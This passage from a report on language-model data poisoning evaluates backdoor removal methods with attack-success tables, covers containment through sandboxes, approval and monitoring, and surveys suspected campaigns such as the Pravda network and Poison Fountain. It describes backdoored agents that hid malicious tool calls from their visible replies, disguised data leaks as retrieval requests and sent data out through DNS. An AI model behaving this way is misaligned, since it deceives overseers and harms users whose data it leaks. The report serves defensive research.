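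How well clean training removes a backdoor also depends on the type of backdoor. In *Lethe*, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored versions of Llama 2 on clean examples of emotion classification. This reduced the attack success rate of one backdoor from 100 to 8.7 per cent, but another, which needed several trigger words together, still worked every time. Clean training usually reduces a model's abilities only slightly and sometimes improves them.

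**Pruning** removes or weakens the parts of the model that the backdoor uses. Li and colleagues' method, DeCNIP, needs the model's weights, 50 harmful questions and 100 ordinary ones. It first searches for strings that make the model respond to harmful requests as it would to harmless ones. It then finds the neurons whose activity changes most when such a string is present and reduces their weights. On average, this affected only 0.1 per cent of the neurons.

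The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 65.2 per cent to 2.9 per cent with the strings the search found, and to 2.5 per cent with the original triggers. The models kept an average of 97 per cent of their performance on tests of conversation, programming and general instructions. In a model with 70 billion weights, the ASR fell from 56.5 to 7.3 per cent. These results are strong for a defence that does not need the original trigger. However, the defence assumes that the payload is compliance with harmful requests, so its search would have no target if the payload were biased advice.

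The search also kept only strings that worked at least 90 per cent as often as the original trigger, a threshold that a real defender could not calculate. And because the search borrows from a technique for finding strings that break the refusals of ordinary models, finding a string that works does not prove that a backdoor exists. More generally, Antoun and colleagues found that features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour, so a method that removes only those features may leave the behaviour intact.

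**Latent adversarial training** attacks the model from inside. In ordinary adversarial training, a developer is unlikely to stumble on the trigger. Here the developer changes the model's internal activity h directly, by a small amount δ chosen to cause as much bad behaviour as possible, and then trains the weights θ to behave well despite the change:

minimise over θ [ maximise over δ: loss(θ, h + δ) ].

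If δ resembles the effect of the trigger, the training should weaken the backdoor. The developer needs the weights and examples of good behaviour, and in the targeted version must also choose which bad behaviour to provoke. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this targeted training improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, but it gives no ASR. The closest measured results are for BEEAR, a related method that makes its changes to the model's internal representations of text. In tests by Chen and colleagues, BEEAR did well against many backdoors, but in Llama 2 it reduced the ASR of the backdoor with several trigger words only from 100 to 83 per cent.

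**Dilution with clean knowledge** mixes the suspect's weights with those of a clean model. Chen and colleagues' method, also called Lethe, fine-tunes the original pretrained model on a small clean dataset, about a tenth of the usual training examples, and merges the result with the suspect. In the simplest form of merging, the new weights are

θ_merged = t × θ_clean + (1 − t) × θ_suspect,

where t sets the share of the clean model. Lethe normally uses a variant that follows a curve between the two sets of weights. It also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

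Merging accounts for most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR). For the Llama 2 backdoor with several trigger words, the definitions alone reduced the ASR from 100 to 98 per cent, merging alone reduced it to 13 per cent, and the two together reduced it to 3 per cent.

The next table compares several methods on a chatbot backdoor that makes the model give harmful answers when certain topics come up in a conversation. Each cell gives the ASR, followed in brackets by the score for normal behaviour without the trigger. The test set had only 100 conversations, so small differences mean little.

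| Method | GPT2-XL | Llama 2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% (71.0%) | 38.0% (95.0%) | 75.0% (74.0%) |
| Clean fine-tuning | 22.0% (77.0%) | 18.5% (96.0%) | 55.0% (84.0%) |
| Pruning, then clean fine-tuning | 24.5% (71.5%) | 3.5% (93.5%) | 85.0% (74.0%) |
| BEEAR | 13.0% (72.5%) | 8.5% (92.0%) | 26.0% (76.0%) |
| Lethe | 9.5% (73.0%) | 8.0% (94.0%) | 16.0% (85.0%) |

The older pruning method in this table removes neurons with little activity on clean data. It worked best of all the methods on Llama 2 but made DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse, so a developer who tested it on only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

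Lethe can also damage a model's normal behaviour. In another DeepSeek-R1 test, it eliminated a backdoor that had worked only 5 per cent of the time, but the score for normal behaviour fell from 93 to 79 per cent. When Chen and colleagues applied the method to models with no backdoor, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the loss is not inevitable.

Lethe requires clean training examples, the suspect model's weights and the pretrained model it was fine-tuned from. Chen and colleagues had in mind a customer who supplies a clean model and pays an outside company to fine-tune it. If the poison entered during pretraining, the supposedly clean model would also contain the backdoor, and mixing the two models might not dilute it.

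### Limiting the damage

Even the better removal methods leave some risk. If an agent has an attack success rate of 2.5 per cent and meets its trigger in 200 tasks, it will carry out the payload about five times. Operators can reduce the harm by limiting what the agent can do.

The principle of least privilege is to give an agent access only to the files, accounts and commands that its task requires. For example, an agent that corrects a web page does not need the customer database. If the agent cannot access login details, a payload designed to leak them cannot do so.

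A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a temporary virtual computer with a copy of the project. If a payload deletes files there, the originals are safe. The sandbox should also restrict where the agent can send data, whether through web requests or other channels. The backdoor in *Model-as-a-Trojan* sends data out through DNS, the system computers use to look up websites' network addresses, so a rule that covered only web traffic could miss it.

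For actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions or the release of private data, the software can require a person's approval. The person needs to see the exact action, not the model's description of it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* notes that Pallakonda and colleagues' date-triggered agents added the malicious tool call to a legitimate one and never mentioned it in their visible replies. It also describes an attack in which the agent disguised leaks as requests to retrieve information, which a hurried reviewer might approve. Asking for approval too often makes careless approvals more likely, because people stop reading the requests.

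Automatic monitoring of tool calls can help when a person cannot check every action. Standard alignment benchmarks did not reveal the date-triggered backdoor, but Pallakonda and colleagues showed that a monitor could catch the extra calls. They could also expose the backdoor by choosing the model's tokens more randomly or examining the distribution of its weights.

Restricting a model's actions does little against text payloads. A sandbox doesn't alter a biased recommendation or a false medical claim, and insecure code does harm after someone copies it out and uses it. Operators have to check such output themselves, for instance by scanning code for security flaws before release or comparing medical statements with a trusted database.

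## What is known of poisoning outside the laboratory

Researchers who study poisoning usually put the poison into the training data themselves, so they know it is there and what it should do. In a real case, an investigator has to establish separately whether somebody placed the content to influence a model, whether it entered a training set, whether it changed a model, and whether anyone was harmed.

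In February 2026, Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quoted a journalist who had spent 20 minutes writing a web page of invented claims about reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claims within 24 hours. They almost certainly found the page by searching the web while they answered, and their weights stayed the same. Schneier calls this poisoning of training data in his title, but pretraining alone takes far longer than a day.

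### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign is Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites copy all their content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources.

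The evidence of intent is strong but circumstantial. The Decoder reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, very few for so much work. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that propagandists had the idea, but not that Pravda's operators were acting on it.

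NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33 per cent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate a month later. They gave 13 prompts to each of four chatbots, four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, but only four cited one to support a false claim.

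Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Obscure prompts cannot explain the whole gap between the two studies' results, because five of the 13 prompts Alyukov and colleagues used came from NewsGuard and another five were just as narrow. But one different prompt could have changed their own 5 per cent figure considerably, because each prompt accounts for 32 answers, more than all the answers that supported a falsehood.

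Almost all the Pravda citations came from the narrow prompts. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids, which are subjects on which reputable outlets have published little. They reason that successful manipulation would have shown up across all kinds of prompts.

These explanations may be compatible. A network that republishes millions of articles will fill many gaps whether or not anyone intends it to, and filling them on purpose is a form of manipulation.

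Audits from 2026 show how much the results depend on the questions asked. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) asked two models only about claims with little or no mainstream coverage. The think tank Demos, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), analysed 3,000 answers about claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran.

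| Audit | What the questions concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False stories on Pravda sites | 33% repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly obscure Pravda claims | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one Russian organisation | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| NPR, 2026 | Recent state-backed falsehoods | About 75% debunked the claim |
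| GDI, 2026 | Claims that mainstream media had hardly covered | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Propaganda and ordinary news | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

GDI's figure includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48 per cent. These are roughly 20 and 34 per cent of all their answers. Greene and Shapiro's low rate is the better guide to ordinary questions about the war. GDI's figure shows what can happen when almost nobody except a propagandist has written about a subject.

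*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6 per cent of cases, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids do not fully explain the pattern. Pravda accounted for only 1 per cent of the citations to hostile sources, and most of the rest led to overt Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual, and the share citing hostile sources did not rise before the election. The researchers therefore attribute the pattern more to the way assistants choose sources in Russian than to coordinated interference.

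### What the models learned in training

All these audits tested finished products, most of which can search the web, so they reveal little about what the models learned. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked at training data directly. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if one crawl of 2 billion pages had contained all 40,000, they would have made up only 0.002 per cent of it, but they might outnumber the honest pages on an obscure subject.

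DFRLab says that training data "has already been compromised". This claim goes further than its evidence on Pravda, because developers filter Common Crawl before they train on it. To test what had got through this filtering, the lab gave an open base model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original text. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, so the test could not show whether Pravda has influenced any model.

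The test did work on older propaganda. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had stored the article at least 17 times. This is good evidence that the text was in the training data, though a model can reproduce a claim without presenting it as true when asked about the subject. The lab could not get the model to reproduce anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of its pages. That result is weaker evidence, because a model may learn a claim without memorising the wording.

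Common Crawl captured many pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms, without their text, because the text loads only when a browser runs a script. Advertisements stayed out of the crawl for the same reason.

The clearest evidence that propaganda changes language models comes from text that was probably not written to influence them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training set, matched text from state-coordinated media. These made up 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents, and up to 24 per cent of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. In a small experiment, they trained an open model further on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original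 model's nearly 80 per cent of the time.

The evidence for commercial models is indirect. The models could complete distinctive phrases from state media 3 to 10 per cent of the time, at least as often as phrases from the general web. Human raters who did not know which answer was which found GPT-3.5's answers about China more favourable in Chinese than in English in 75.3 per cent of comparisons, but found no real difference on other subjects. Training data is a plausible cause, but Waight and colleagues could not inspect it.

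Chinese officials have long coordinated the press to influence readers. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that such efforts can affect language models unintentionally. This is not data poisoning unless someone intends to change a model, though the effect on users may be the same. The effect may be stronger in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur web data it examined.

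Developers can respond by filtering their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing blacklisted sites in every language and screening Russian text more strictly on subjects where Russian law suppresses other views.

### Campaigns by opponents of AI

Some opponents of AI openly publish corrupted text for crawlers to collect. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, says on its website that it considers machine intelligence a threat to humanity and wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to Futurism, an anonymous source told The Register that the group's members work for major American AI companies. It was unclear then how many websites would take part, or whether AI companies could easily filter out the material.

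SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project was encouraged by research in which a small amount of poisoned data had a large effect. But general damage to a model depends on the share of its training data that is corrupted, and a protest project's text is diluted by the rest of the web. The one page that *Anti-AI in the Wild* traced from such a site into a public training collection was harmless, and nobody has shown that text from these sites made a commercial model worse.

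By August 2026, journalists were describing a wider movement. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* explains that supporters hope unreliable models will discourage companies from scraping creative work and building ever larger systems. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compares the practice with sabotage by workers in labour disputes. The comparison fits the motive, but a poisoned model may harm people who have no part in the dispute.

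TechRadar warns that models used by hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower datasets and fewer security checks. Large AI companies are the intended targets, but they can better afford to filter their data, so poisoning could easily harm those with the weakest filters instead.

The movement's most visible success came through search results rather than training. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI, with 46,000 followers, spread the false story that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's search summary repeated it for some time. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, published on 25 June, Dellinger (2026) blames both the activists and the AI, which combined its sources badly. DuckDuckGo used existing models from other companies, which could not have learned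 the story in training in less than three weeks, so the summary must have drawn on search results. The false answer has apparently been corrected, which would have been much harder if the story had been in the weights.

### Malicious models on public repositories

The malicious models that researchers disclosed on Hugging Face in February 2024 contained ordinary malware, not learned backdoors.

Models with learned backdoors can also be downloaded, but the clearest example is benign. Gaperon's developers planted its language-switching triggers for research and disclosed them. The security lecturer who made a backdoored model for under 100 dollars did so as a demonstration. Malware is much easier to find than a learned backdoor, so it is bound to dominate the public record whatever attackers are doing.

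### Why silence is weak evidence

| Case | Placed to influence a model? | In a training set? | Changed a model? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Probably | In Common Crawl; later use unconfirmed | Not shown | Some false answers, through search |
| Chinese state media | Probably not | Yes | Yes in an experiment; probably in commercial models | Slanted answers; effect on users unmeasured |
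| Poison Fountain | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Rabies story | Yes | Not shown | No; the answer came from search | A false answer, later corrected |
| Hot-dog page | Yes, as a test | Not shown | No; the answers came from search | Trivial |
| Malicious files on Hugging Face | No; the attack used code | Not applicable | Not through training | Risk to anyone who loaded them |

None of these cases is a confirmed backdoor that an outsider planted in a deployed model. How far such a gap in the record should reassure anyone depends on the chance that an attack would have come to light. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody has planted a backdoor in a particular model, and that people would discover and report one 10 per cent of the time. If there is no report, the chance becomes

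0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18 per cent,

which is hardly lower than before. If people would report 90 per cent of such attacks, it would fall to about 2 per cent.

Crude sabotage is more likely to be reported than a backdoor, because many users would notice if a model became much worse. Backdoors would probably be reported rarely, since few users would set one off or recognise the result. Outsiders cannot inspect most commercial models, and a company that found a backdoor might prefer to remove it quietly.

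Attackers may also have had little reason to try. One web page can change a chatbot's answer within a day, while an attacker who targets pretraining may wait months without knowing whether any of the text entered the training data. Carlini and colleagues searched for split-view attacks and found none. Their result is stronger evidence against poisoning than a lack of reports, but the search covered only one method and two image datasets.
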